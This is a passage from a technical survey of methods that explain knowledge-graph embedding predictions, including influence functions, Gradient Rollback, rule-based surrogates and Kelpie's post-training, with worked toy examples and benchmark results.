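Suppose we add noise only to Ana's vector and use the raw scores. When her vector is (a, b), France scores 2a + b, the Lyon fact 2a and the Spanish fact b. France's score is the sum of the other two, so without a penalty both facts get a weight of 1. As λ grows, the Spanish fact's weight shrinks four times as fast, because its score varies less across the noisy copies. LinkLogic would then favour Lyon too, but by a margin that depends on λ, a setting of the explainer.

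The links in a path need not be training facts. To explain why the model took Edith Frank-Hollander to be Anne Frank's parent, LinkLogic cited (Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank), although Margot was Anne's sister. The dataset, FB13, has no sibling relation, and Kumar-Singh and colleagues think the model used "spouse", which is also symmetric, as a stand-in. This is useful to know about the model, and a search restricted to training facts could not have found it. But nobody can delete a fact that was never in the data, so the path can't be a necessary explanation.

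Kumar-Singh and colleagues also built the Parents Benchmark, which covers 6,260 parent-child facts and lists the commonsense paths that could explain each one. For (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart), the path through her brother Wolfgang to their shared parent has a confidence of 1, because the dataset defines siblings as having the same two parents. The path through her mother Anna to Anna's husband has a confidence of 0.5, because a mother's husband may not be the father. The paths LinkLogic ranked first were about 40% more relevant than those of a baseline that picks the highest-scoring path. When the reverse fact, such as (Leopold, child, Maria), was available, that type of fact ranked first 95% of the time.

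Those results are mostly about plausibility, since paths score well on the benchmark if people find them convincing, whether or not the model relies on them. The test with reverse facts is still a fair sanity check. To measure faithfulness to the model, Kumar-Singh and colleagues computed R² on noisy copies kept out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variation in the prediction's score that the weighted paths account for, and it averaged 0.29 for true facts. They call this consistently high, which seems generous when 71% of the variation remains unexplained. For false facts R² was about 0.01, and LinkLogic usually returned no explanation at all, as it should. All of these results come from ComplEx on one dataset, and most of the family links were in the training data in at least one direction, so the experiments mainly test explanations of facts the model had already seen.

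### Approximating removal

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them in 2017 as a way of explaining machine-learning models. Write θ for all the numbers that training adjusts, ℓ(x, θ) for the loss on a training fact x, and L(θ) for the total loss. Training looks for the θ that minimises L. At that point the gradient ∇L, the list of L's derivatives, is zero. Without x, the loss is L − ℓ(x), and its minimum lies at a different point θ′, where

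∇L(θ′) = ∇ℓ(x, θ′)

If θ′ is close to θ, the left side is roughly H(θ′ − θ). H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of L, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The right side is roughly the same gradient taken at θ, so

θ′ − θ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ)

and the score s of the prediction changes by about

∇s · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ)

From right to left, the fact's gradient gives the direction in which the vectors move when the fact is removed from training, the inverse Hessian determines how far they move, and ∇s converts that movement into a change in score.

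Both of Ana's facts score 2, so if plausibility is p = 1/(1 + e^−score), p is 0.88 for each. If the loss on a true fact is −log p and all other vectors stay fixed, both facts pull on her vector with the same factor, 1 − p = 0.12, but the Lyon fact pulls along (2, 0) and the Spanish fact along (0, 1). If the loss curved equally in every direction, deleting the Lyon fact would lower France's score four times as much as deleting the Spanish one, the same ratio as in the gradient-shift method. But the Lyon fact also adds four times as much curvature along the first coordinate as the Spanish fact adds along the second. If these two facts supplied all the curvature, deleting either one would have the same effect. Which fact has more influence therefore depends on the false triples and the penalty, and someone who has only the vectors and the training facts knows neither.

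Using the Hessian makes the influence estimate the same in every rescaled version of a DistMult model, as long as the loss depends only on scores, because rescaling a coordinate changes the gradients and the curvature in ways that cancel. When H covers all the vectors at once, however, it has no inverse, because moving θ along a rescaling changes no score and the loss is therefore flat in that direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every diagonal entry of H. Because damping treats all coordinates alike, it makes the estimate depend on the scaling again.

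The Hessian is also very large. A model of FB15k with 100 coordinates per vector has about 1.6 million numbers, so its Hessian has about 2.7 trillion entries. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) reports running out of memory with vectors longer than ten coordinates, even on very small graphs.

### Shrinking the Hessian to one vector

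Their own method, CRIAGE, considers only training facts that have the same tail as the prediction, and it assumes that deleting one of them moves only the tail's vector. In DistMult and ConvE, the score is the inner product of the tail with a vector z made from the head and relation. For a fact x with vector zₓ and plausibility p, CRIAGE estimates the change in the prediction's score as

−(1 − p) z · (Hₜ + p(1 − p) zₓzₓᵀ)⁻¹ zₓ

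where Hₜ is the Hessian for the tail alone. With 100 coordinates it has 10,000 entries instead of trillions. The term zₓzₓᵀ, the table of products of the coordinates of zₓ, represents the curvature that x itself contributes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derived the formula for adding a fact and reversed its sign for deletion. Strictly, a deleted fact takes its curvature away with it, so the plus inside the brackets should be a minus. The difference is negligible when a fact is one of hundreds, but it understates the influence of a fact that holds the tail's vector in place almost alone.

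The estimates were checked on ten predictions from each of two tiny graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities). Each fact around a prediction was deleted in turn, and the model was retrained after each deletion to find the true order of influence. This order was compared with the estimated one using rank correlation, where 1 means that the two orders are the same.

| Estimate | Nations | Kinship |
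|---|---|---|
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| The fact's own score | −0.01 | 0.01 |

These are impressive numbers for the Hessian, and they suggest that a fact's influence cannot be judged from its score alone. However, Lawrence and colleagues point out that Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not retrain in the ordinary way. They started from the already trained model or used unusual settings to make sure that training converged. This favours estimates that assume the model moves only slightly, from one minimum to another nearby.

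Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used CRIAGE to find wrong facts in training data. They planted one wrong fact near each of 100 training facts and retrained DistMult, expecting the wrong fact to have the least influence on its neighbour. When the wrong fact had the right relation and a random head, CRIAGE identified it 55% of the time, compared with 26% for choosing the lowest-scoring fact and 20% for guessing. They also collected the patterns behind CRIAGE's choices on YAGO3-10, a graph of general knowledge. For ConvE, these included the faulty inference that a place located in one country is also located in a neighbouring country.

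The restriction to shared tails seriously limits CRIAGE's explanations. It could select neither of Ana's two facts, because neither has France as its tail. It would search other facts about France, such as other people's citizenships, and so explain how France's vector came about instead of why the model predicts that Ana is French. This may be why CRIAGE's deletions had the least effect on average ranks and top answers in the comparison by Lonardi and colleagues.

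### Weakening a link instead of deleting it

Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019), in *ExplaiNE*, avoid deletion altogether. They work with plain networks, such as friendships, where all links are of one kind. Deleting a single link, they argue, can reshape the loss so much that training settles in a different minimum, and the resulting change in the prediction is then erratic and hard to interpret. ExplaiNE therefore estimates what would happen if a link became very slightly weaker. It gives an existing link the weight a = 1 and computes the derivative of the predicted probability g with respect to a:

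dg/da = −∇g · H⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

Here F is the gradient of the training objective, and ∂F/∂a is the rate at which F changes with the link's weight. The formula has the same three parts as the influence function, but it is exact for an infinitely small change if the model is at an optimum and H is invertible. H has no inverse when the objective has flat directions, which is common because moving every node by the same amount often leaves the objective unchanged. In that case, Kang and colleagues use a substitute for the inverse that skips those directions.

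For the embedding method studied most closely, the formula compares two arrows from node i, one to the predicted partner j and one to an existing neighbour k. Without the Hessian, the link to k has more estimated influence the further k lies in the direction of j. The Hessian then gives less weight to directions in which the model's predictions for many other nodes are uncertain.

Like CRIAGE, the fast version of ExplaiNE lets only one vector move, that of node i. On a network of 796 characters from the *Game of Thrones* books, with eight coordinates, the full calculation took about 25 minutes for one pair of nodes and the fast version took about a millisecond. With two coordinates, both versions always chose the same top explanation. This is good evidence for the one-vector shortcut, at least in such a small embedding, but it doesn't show that the derivative predicts the effect of deleting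 a link, because both versions compute the same derivative. Kang and colleagues also checked explanations against outside information, such as whether the films cited as reasons for a recommendation shared its genres. The explanations matched this information more than chance would predict, which again supports only their plausibility.

A derivative can also mislead about the effect of deletion. If two links each hold a node in place, slightly weakening either one may barely move the node, because the other compensates. Both derivatives will then be small, even though removing both links could move the node a long way.

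### Subtracting what a fact did

Gradient Rollback needs no Hessian, because the developer has recorded every fact's updates during training. Once training is over, the method estimates the influence of fact x on a prediction d as

f(w; d) − f(w − γₓ; d)

where w stands for the finished vectors, γₓ for the sum of the updates that x caused, and f for the predicted probability or score. Only facts that share an entity or a relation with the prediction can have any influence. Suppose the record shows that the Lyon fact moved Ana's vector by (0.5, 0) in total. Subtracting that leaves her at (0.5, 2), where France scores 3 and Spain 3.25, so the estimate is that the model would have predicted Spain.

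This leaves out the reaction of the other facts. Each update depends on where the vectors are at the time, so if the Lyon fact had never pulled on Ana, the Spanish fact would have pulled differently too. Lawrence and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If f lies between 0 and 1, the learning rate at step t is at most c/t and never rises, and training takes T steps on n facts, then the expected error is less than

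Λ = (1 + 1/βc)/(n − 1) × (cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

L limits how steep f can be, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For DistMult's score with vectors of length 1, Lawrence and colleagues derive L = 2 and β = 4. With those values and 100 passes through a graph of 270,000 facts, one fact at a time, Λ is about 0.04 when c = 0.25, which would be a useful guarantee for a probability. When c = 1, Λ is about 5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

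A deeper problem is that the guarantee doesn't show that Gradient Rollback can tell an influential fact from an irrelevant one. Λ is also a known limit on how much deleting one fact can change the prediction, a result that Lawrence and colleagues adapt before proving their own. An estimator that always returned zero influence would therefore also have an expected error of at most Λ. The theorem does show that Gradient Rollback's expected error is small when training is stable, but in that case no single fact has much influence.

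The experimental evidence is mixed. Lawrence and colleagues report a high correlation between the probabilities that Gradient Rollback predicts and those they found after retraining, and the correlation rose when they limited the lengths of the vectors. But both probabilities start from the same original value, so they could correlate well even if the estimated changes were poor. On FB15k-237, deleting the single fact that the method rated highest changed DistMult's top answer barely more often than deleting a random neighbouring fact, and changed ComplEx's slightly less often. The method did clearly better when it could choose ten facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that deleting a single fact chosen by the method did about as little harm as deleting a random one. They suggest that the method ignores the prediction being explained, which is puzzling because its last step rescores that prediction.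 They also suggest, more convincingly, that the method probably works well only when training handles one fact at a time, because otherwise it is hard to tell which fact caused which update.

An outsider can run only some of these methods on a finished model:

| Method | Access it needs | What its numbers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient shift | Vectors, score function and training facts | Sensitivity: which facts' scores fall with the prediction's |
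| LinkLogic | Vectors and score function | Sensitivity: which path scores vary with the prediction's |
| Influence function | The above, training facts, and the loss and false triples from the training recipe | Dependence on the data, for a small move from the present vectors |
| CRIAGE | As for the influence function | The same, but only through the tail's vector |
| ExplaiNE | Vectors, links and the training objective | Dependence on the data, for a slight weakening of one link |
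| Gradient Rollback | Training record | The direct effect of a fact's updates in one training run |

### Is the curvature worth computing?

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the influence function with much simpler measures. Gradient similarity compares the loss gradients of the prediction and the training fact, leaving out the Hessian. Instance similarity doesn't use the loss. For DistMult, it multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors coordinate by coordinate and compares the resulting lists of products. These products, and therefore instance similarity, stay the same under every rescaling, and an outsider with the vectors and training facts can compute them. The measure doesn't help in Ana's case, where the prediction's list is (2, 2), the Lyon fact's is (2, 0) and the Spanish fact's is (0, 2), so both facts are equally similar to the prediction.

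Instance similarity did surprisingly well on real graphs. For 100 correct predictions by DistMult on WN18RR, deleting the one fact with the highest cosine similarity and retraining cut the MRR from 1 to 0.25, while deleting the fact chosen by the influence function cut it to 0.28. Gradient similarity did about as well as the influence function on most models. The clearest exception to instance similarity's good results was ConvE on WN18RR, where it hardly beat random choices but gradient-based methods worked well. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the computationally heavy Hessian is avoidable.

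That seems to contradict the results on Nations and Kinship, where leaving out the Hessian ruined the estimates for one graph and weakened them for the other, but the two experiments measured different things. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the order of all candidate facts, while Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted only the top one. In a sparse graph like WN18RR, where a prediction often depends on very few facts, a crude measure may be enough to find the most important one. Damping could also explain part of the agreement. The larger the damping constant, the less the original curvature matters, until the influence function ranks facts exactly as gradient similarity does. Bhardwaj and colleagues had to add enough damping to make every curvature positive, and estimated the product with the inverse Hessian from samples instead of calculating it. Their influence function may therefore have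 lost some of the accuracy that the exact version had on the tiny graphs.

On the denser FB15k-237, no method did much better than deleting a random neighbouring fact. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that predictions there depend on groups of facts. This is a problem for every first-order estimate, because such estimates treat a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences. If either of two facts is enough to keep an answer ranked first, each has little influence alone, and the sum stays small even though deleting both would change the answer. Rossi and colleagues give an example from YAGO3-10, where a model correctly placed the town of Penarth in Wales. The gradient-shift method and CRIAGE both selected the fact that Penarth is in South Wales as the explanation. Deleting it changed nothing, since the graph also placed the town in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan.

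The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that deleting a fact moves the minimum only slightly. Trained neural models often violate these assumptions. Even DistMult, which multiplies one learned vector by another, has a loss with many minima and flat directions. ConvE adds several layers, and when Bhardwaj and colleagues tried CRIAGE on it, the program stopped with an error because the Hessian had no inverse. They saw no systematic way to choose training settings that would prevent this. Damping prevents the error, but the estimate then applies to an altered loss.

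Another response is to change what the estimate is meant to predict. ExplaiNE considers only tiny changes. Wei and colleagues judge the estimate against further training rather than full retraining. Retraining may end in a different minimum from the one the estimate describes, so an influence function that disagrees with retraining hasn't necessarily failed. This is a good defence of influence functions as measures of sensitivity, but it doesn't help someone who wants a necessary explanation, which is defined in terms of retraining.

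Most methods that approximate removal need the loss, which an outsider would have to guess. A sensible-looking ranking of facts would be weak evidence that the guess was right, since Zhang, Deng and colleagues got informative attributions even from untrained models. A better check is to repeat the calculation with several plausible losses and penalties. In Ana's case, a modest change in curvature is enough to reverse the ranking of the two facts, and an outsider who saw this would know not to trust either ranking.

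## What can neighbouring vectors and mined rules explain?

Most of the methods in the previous section give each fact a score but leave the reader to work out how the fact bears on the prediction. A rule such as "people born in a city tend to be citizens of the country it lies in" explains how the Lyon fact is connected to Ana's French citizenship. Explainers can look for such rules in the facts around entities with similar vectors, in the graph as a whole, or in the model's own answers. How much we can learn about the model from a rule depends largely on which of these sources it came from.

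### From similar vectors to a shared pattern

KGEPrisma, the explainer of Wehner and colleagues, needs the vectors and the training facts but no retraining. It assumes that a model gives similar vectors to entities with similar surroundings in the graph. If so, the surroundings of a prediction's nearest neighbours should show what the model relied on. For the predicted fact (Alice, knows, Bob), the method takes five steps:

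1. Find the nearest training facts. In the simplest version, join the vectors of Alice, "knows" and Bob end to end, do the same for every training fact, and keep the k facts at the smallest Euclidean distance. Wehner and colleagues used k = 40.
2. Build real and corrupted pairs. Keep the head-tail pairs among these neighbours that the graph links by "knows", such as (Carol, Dave). For each one, make a corrupted pair by swapping the head or tail for a random entity.
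3. List the patterns around each pair. Follow every walk of limited length (one to three links in the experiments) that starts or ends at the head or tail, and replace the entities with their classes. "Carol knows Anja, who works with Dave" becomes "Head knows a person who works with Tail". Such a pattern is a clause, and its frequency is its share of all the clauses found around the pair.
4. Train a simple second model, the surrogate, to tell real pairs from corrupted ones by the frequencies of their clauses. A pair at distance d from the prediction gets the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls, so the closest neighbours count most. Keep the clauses that best identify real pairs.
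5. Put entities back into these clauses to produce the explanation.

Wehner and colleagues tried three surrogates. One is a set of decision trees, which rates a clause by how well it separates real pairs from corrupted ones. The trees measure how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each kind of pair. With four real and four corrupted pairs of equal weight, the impurity is 0.5. If a clause occurs around all four real pairs and one corrupted pair, splitting on it leaves a group of five with impurity 0.32 and a group of three with impurity 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.2, so the clause reduces impurity by 0.3. A clause that occurs around only two real pairs and no corrupted ones reduces it by about 0.17. The other surrogates are a linear model and a method that also detects nonlinear dependence. The best surrogate in tests varied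 with the model and the graph.

The paper's example shows the three forms that an explanation can take:

| Form | Strongest clause (relevance 0.54) | Next clause (relevance 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If Alice knows a person who works with Bob, she knows Bob | If Alice knows a person who is Bob's sibling, she knows Bob |
| Instance | Alice knows Tom, who works with Bob | Alice knows Pedro, who is Bob's sibling |
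| Analogy | Carol knows Anja, who works with Dave, and Carol knows Dave | Carol knows Jan, who is Dave's sibling, and Carol knows Dave |

Only the instance consists of facts about Alice and Bob, so it is the natural candidate for a necessary explanation. But the clauses come from the surroundings of the neighbouring pairs, and they may not hold around Alice and Bob. If Tom weren't in the graph, the analogy with Carol and Dave would look just as convincing, even though Alice and Bob would lack the link it describes.

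KGEPrisma uses the model's vectors to determine which pairs count as neighbours and how much weight each gets, but it takes the labels "real" and "corrupted" from the graph and a random draw. It never uses the score function. Reversing the sign of every score would make the model rank its worst answer first, but KGEPrisma would still give the same explanation for (Alice, knows, Bob).

The random swaps also limit what the surrogate can explain. Swapping Dave for a random entity might produce (Carol, Lisbon), and almost any clause about people is enough to identify that pair as corrupted. A reader more often wants to know why the model ranked Bob above other people. Taking the swaps from the model's other high-ranking answers would suit that question better, and would make the explanation depend on the model's scores again.

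For TransE, an outsider can at least check an explanation against the score function afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, TransE predicts that "bacteria family" is a broader term (a hypernym) for the Treponemataceae family in WN18RR. KGEPrisma cites three facts: the order Spirochaetales has the Treponemataceae as a member, the division Eubacteria has the Spirochaetales as a member, and Eubacteria also has "bacteria family" as a member. Write m for the vector of the "has member" relation. Going from the Treponemataceae up two links and down one gives

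−m − m + m = −m

Wehner and colleagues also report that KGEPrisma often explains TransE's hypernym predictions by a single "has member" fact in reverse, which suggests that the vector for "hypernym" is close to −m. If it is, the three facts put the two entities almost exactly where the prediction requires. Comparing the two relation vectors would show whether they are related in this way, but KGEPrisma doesn't compare them.

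Some predictions do not follow from any pattern in the surrounding facts. Most of the FB15k-237 predictions that Wehner and colleagues set out to explain for TransE were self-loops, such as a fact that links Virginia Tech to itself as its own campus. They conclude that the model memorised these facts. The score function suggests a simpler explanation. For a self-loop, h + r − h = r, so the score is −‖r‖ whatever the entity. If training has shrunk r almost to zero, TransE will rank nearly every entity highly as its own campus, including entities with no such fact in the training data. The length of r would then explain the prediction, and searching the facts around Virginia Tech would not reveal it.

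### Do similar vectors mean similar facts?

KGEPrisma assumes that the model treats entities with similar vectors alike and that these entities have similar facts in the graph. The first assumption is true of any smooth score function if the vectors are close enough. In the Ana example, France and Lyon have the same vector, (2, 1), so swapping one for the other never changes a fact's score. The same example shows how the second assumption can fail, since France is a country and Lyon is a city.

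Hubert and colleagues found limited agreement between an entity's neighbours in the graph and its neighbours among the vectors, which bears on this second claim. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares the first entry of both lists of neighbours, then the first two, and so on, and averages the share of entries in common at each step. For the lists (A, B, C) and (B, A, D), the shares are 0, 1 and 2/3, so the overlap is 0.56.

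On FB15k-237, the overlap between an entity's ten nearest neighbours by vector and its ten nearest by directly shared facts ranged from 0.18 for TransE to 0.37 for ConvE. This is far better than chance in a graph of 14,541 entities, but most of the neighbours still differed. When entities were compared by two-step paths instead, no model exceeded 0.13. The overlap was much higher on AIFB, a small graph of 2,389 entities, at 0.39 to 0.71.

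These averages combine very different results for different kinds of entity. On YAGO4-19K, another graph of general knowledge, TransE reached 0.64 for Spanish municipalities but 0.33 for music playlists. For baseball players in FB15k-237, TransE reached 0.15 and TuckER, a more flexible multiplicative model, reached 0.63. An explanation built on neighbours may therefore be reasonable for one prediction and poor for the next, and the model's overall accuracy is little help in telling which. MRR correlated strongly with the overlap of the top ten neighbours only when Hubert and colleagues judged similarity by directly shared facts, and with the overlap of the top hundred only when they judged it by two-step paths. Each correlation rests on just six datasets.

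Hubert and colleagues also counted which relations the vector neighbours had in common. For music groups in YAGO4-19K, "genre" accounted for 81% to 90% of the facts shared with the top ten neighbours in all seven link prediction models. If a band's neighbours are mostly other bands of the same genre, clauses about genre will be common around them whichever relation is being predicted. This makes an explainer's task harder, because the surrogate has to pick out the clauses relevant to the prediction.

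These results show that KGEPrisma's premise needs checking for each model and each kind of entity, but they don't refute the method. Hubert and colleagues compared single entities by cosine similarity, while KGEPrisma compares whole facts and needs only that neighbours share the relevant pattern. The neighbours can also change with the random seed, and in DistMult, rescaling the vectors can change them without changing any score.

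### Rules from the graph alone

One way to avoid depending on the vectors is to ignore the model. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use a program called AnyBURL, which spends 100 seconds learning rules from the training facts. A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. For (Miyuki Sawashiro, nationality, Japan), the explainer checks which rules lead to that fact and picks the most confident one, here with a confidence of 0.76:

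(X, born, Z) and (Z, located, Y) → (X, nationality, Y)

The explainer then cites the facts that satisfy the left side of the rule, namely that Sawashiro was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. If several places could fill Z, it picks one at random. Other rules mention particular entities. For example, the explainer attributes the prediction that cheese contains carbohydrate to the fact that milk does, using the rule that cheese usually contains what milk contains (confidence 0.86).

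The explainer never uses the model, so it returns the same explanation for TransE, DistMult and ConvE, apart from differences caused by random choices. It would even explain a fact that the model ranks last. This counts as explaining a model only if the vectors encode the regularities of the graph and rules can express those regularities. Betz and colleagues state both assumptions. They allow only rules with one or two facts on the left, because earlier work suggested that embedding models represent longer paths poorly. Their method therefore could not have produced KGEPrisma's three-fact explanation for the Treponemataceae.

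Yet in deletion tests the explainer did about as well as methods with full access to the model. Betz and colleagues take this as a sign that rules can partly explain embedding models. That seems right for WN18RR, where many of the tested predictions were reversed training facts. For example, the graph already contained (break, related_form, breakable), and the model had to predict the same fact with head and tail exchanged. Any competent learner would use the training fact, so any competent explainer would cite it. The claim is harder to support for FB15k-237. The graph also records that Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor and lives in Tokyo, and other rules derive her nationality from each of these facts. The explainer chooses between the rules by their confidence in the graph, but a model could weight them quite differently.

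A sensible-looking explanation doesn't settle this. In another of Wehner and colleagues' examples, DistMult predicts that an actor's net worth is in US dollars. KGEPrisma explains the prediction by the dollar budgets of the actor's films, while the AnyBURL explainer uses an award nomination shared with another actor, which Wehner and colleagues call irrelevant. The film budgets are more plausible, but if most net worths in the graph are in dollars, the model may not have needed either fact to make the prediction.

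eXpath, an explainer from Sun, Shi and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, uses the model to filter the rules. It works in three stages:

1. Find all paths of up to three links between the head and tail, and group those with the same sequence of relations.
2. For each sequence, make a copy of the head without its facts of the relevant relation, relearn that copy's vector by post-training, and see how far the prediction's score falls. Do the same for the tail. Drop the sequence unless both scores fall, and turn the rest into rules. Also add rules about single properties, such as "anime films tend to be in Japanese".
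3. Score each fact by the rules that it supports, and cite the highest-scoring facts.

Because it needs post-training, eXpath works only for someone who knows the training recipe. Sun and colleagues measure the fall in score as

relevance = 1 − (score with the copy / original score)

This works if the scores are positive. If a TransE score falls from −2 to −3, the formula gives −0.5, even though the missing facts mattered. An implementation therefore has to treat models with negative scores differently.

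In the last stage, a fact that supports several rules gets the score 1 − (1 − c₁w₁)(1 − c₂w₂)…. Here c is a rule's confidence, reduced if the rule has few examples behind it, and w is the fact's importance within the rule. If two rules have confidences 0.6 and 0.5 and the fact has importance 1 in both, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The formula treats the rules as independent evidence, but rules mined from one graph often overlap, as "born in Tokyo" and "lives in Tokyo" do. Facts that support many similar rules may therefore score too high. The model determines which paths are kept, but these scores depend mainly on how well each rule fits the graph.

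### Rules that imitate the model

A surrogate can also learn rules from the model's own classifications of facts, as XKE, by Gusmão and colleagues, does. This ties the rules to the model more closely than KGEPrisma or AnyBURL does. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Galárraga, 2023) studies which design choices make such a surrogate imitate the model accurately. As in XKE, a cutoff on the model's scores divides facts into accepted and rejected. A rule-mining program then looks for rules that predict these labels from the graph, and logistic regression gives each rule a weight.

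A surrogate's rules can be limited to variables, as in "people speak the official language of their birthplace", or allowed to name particular entities (constants), as in "people born in Chicago are American". Surrogates also differ in how much of the model they imitate. A global surrogate covers all facts with a given relation, a local one covers a cluster of facts with similar vectors, and a per-fact one covers only facts that share the head or tail of the prediction.

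The table gives the results on FB15k-237 as AUC, the chance that the surrogate scores a randomly chosen accepted fact above a rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. HolE is another model that multiplies vectors.

| Model | Rules | Global | Local | Per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | Variables only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| ComplEx | With constants | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| TransE | Variables only | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
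| TransE | With constants | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| HolE | Variables only | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| HolE | With constants | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Constants helped much more than locality did, though locality mattered more when the surrogate had to rank candidates for a missing head. For ComplEx, the surrogate's MRR on that task rose from 0.31 with global rules to 0.44 with per-fact rules, both with constants. Missing heads are generally harder to predict because, as Galárraga points out, naming one person's nationality is easier than listing all the citizens of the USA.

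These gains require many more rules. For ComplEx, the global surrogates with variables only used 730 rules and covered 18 of the 237 relations. Local surrogates with constants covered 130 relations but used 507,000 rules, too many for anyone to read. Because the richer rules cover more relations, the columns and rows average over different facts, so the increase from 0.71 to 0.93 isn't a like-for-like comparison. On WN18RR, the program found no rules without constants, and with constants the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.73.

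Some of the rules would matter to anyone relying on the model. For example, ComplEx tended to predict that authors are men, a bias that a rule without constants could not have expressed. The rules also differed between models. ComplEx had global rules with constants for 47 relations, and only three of those relations had any rule in common with TransE. The two models may rely on different information, as Galárraga suggests, but some of the difference may come from the fitting. When several rules make nearly the same predictions, small differences in the data can shift the logistic regression's weight from one rule to another. "Born in Chicago" and "has lived in Brooklyn", for example, may have predicted American nationality almost equally well. Running the procedure twice on each model would show how much of the difference comes from the fitting.

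Galárraga also notes that such rules don't establish causes. A rule can match the model's predictions about authors' gender even if the model relied on another trait that male authors in the graph share.

### When the model doesn't respect logic

A rule looks like a piece of reasoning: if the left side holds, so does the right. The model may not work that way. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, tested how well embedding models respect logic. They work with knowledge bases, which contain general statements as well as facts. In their example, every PhD student is a student, no student is a professor, and Alice is a PhD student. It follows that Alice is a student (an entailed statement) and that she is not a professor (so "Alice is a professor" is contradictory). Whether she is a teaching assistant remains undetermined. They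 propose four criteria, each stricter than the one before:

1. Discrimination: every entailed statement scores above every contradictory one.
2. Logical admissibility: every contradictory statement scores below all the others, including the undetermined ones.
3. Monotonic logical faithfulness: contradictory statements score lowest, undetermined ones in the middle and entailed ones highest.
4. Probabilistic logical faithfulness: the undetermined statements are also in the right order, with those that hold in more of the possible worlds scoring higher.

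A possible world answers every open question without contradicting the knowledge base. Suppose we add the rule that every lab demonstrator is a teaching assistant. Alice can then be neither, only a teaching assistant, or both. She is a teaching assistant in two of these three worlds and a lab demonstrator in one, so a model that meets the fourth criterion scores "teaching assistant" higher.

None of the seven models that Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested met all four. On a small knowledge base about pizza, they measured how often each model misordered a random trio of one contradictory, one undetermined and one entailed statement, each saying that one class falls within another. Random scores would give an error rate of five in six, or 0.83. The rate was 0.82 for both ComplEx and DistMult, and 0.79 for TransE. The best result, 0.73, came from EmEL++, a model designed for this kind of logic. TransE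 had the highest MRR, but scored a contradictory statement at least as high as an undetermined one 61% of the time.

The simple models may have done badly partly because they were poorly trained. The pizza data contained only 62 training statements of this type, and DistMult's MRR was 0.05. On a slice of the Gene Ontology with 546 such statements, the best model's error rate fell to 0.50. Results also depended on the type of statement. The three models designed for logic handled statements such as "no student is a professor" almost perfectly, but two of them got statements about the overlap of two classes almost exactly backwards. Mashkova and Hoehndorf attribute this to a term missing from the released code.

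Ordinary training does little to prevent these errors, because it treats "Alice is a professor" and "Alice is a teaching assistant" alike, as false triples, if neither is in the graph. When Mashkova and Hoehndorf instead drew all the false examples from contradictory statements, errors fell in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, though by at most 0.13.

"Faithful" here describes how well a model conforms to a knowledge base. In the rest of this subject it describes how well an explanation reflects a model, and the two are independent. For example, a model might wrongly rank "professor" first for Alice because she has published papers, as professors do. The model is then unfaithful to the knowledge base, but an explanation that cites her papers is faithful to the model. An explainer limited to logically valid reasons could not correctly explain this ranking.

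A mined rule is safer to read as a tendency in the model's predictions than as a premise the model uses to produce them. Even a very accurate rule may describe only part of what the model does. DistMult gives (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan) and (Japan, nationality, Sawashiro) the same score because its formula ignores direction. The rule about birthplaces implies only the first triple, so it can't fully explain how DistMult scores them.

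Anyone who can query the score function and see the training facts can test whether a rule describes the model. For the birthplace rule, they would take many people whose birthplace is in the graph and count how often the model ranks the matching country first. They would also need to check how often the model ranks Japan first for people born elsewhere. If it does so about as often as for people born in Japan, the rule may describe the graph well, but it doesn't explain why the model ranked Japan first for Sawashiro.

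## How do explainers that retrain part of the model work?

A rule can match a model's answers without showing how those answers would change if the training data changed. Kelpie, an explainer by Rossi and colleagues, tests this more directly by retraining one vector at a time. To explain (Ana, citizen_of, France), it adds a copy of Ana to the finished model and learns a vector for the copy from all of Ana's facts except the Lyon fact. It then checks whether France still ranks first. This requires the training recipe as well as the vectors and the training facts.

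### Relearning one vector

Rossi and colleagues call this step post-training. For a prediction (h, r, t) and a set X of facts that might explain it, it works like this:

1. Make a copy of h with exactly the same training facts. Start it at a random vector and train that vector on those facts, while freezing every other vector and all shared weights.
2. Make a second copy in the same way, but leave out the facts in X.
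3. Find the rank of t for each copy and compare the two.

The explainer uses the unchanged copy as its baseline instead of h's original vector because training starts from random numbers and shuffles the facts, so a relearned vector would differ somewhat from the original even with every fact in place. Comparing two relearned vectors removes part of that difference. Rossi and colleagues found that this helped in some cases, such as when h has very few facts or when the original training stopped before h's vector had settled.

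Post-training takes little compute because it uses only a small part of the graph. An average entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37 training facts, so Kelpie fits one vector to a few dozen facts instead of fitting nearly 15,000 vectors to 270,000 facts.

Suppose training gives Ana the smallest vector that makes each of her facts score 2. If her vector is (a, b), the Lyon fact scores 2a and the Spanish fact scores b.

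| Facts kept | Ana's vector | France's score | Spain's score | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
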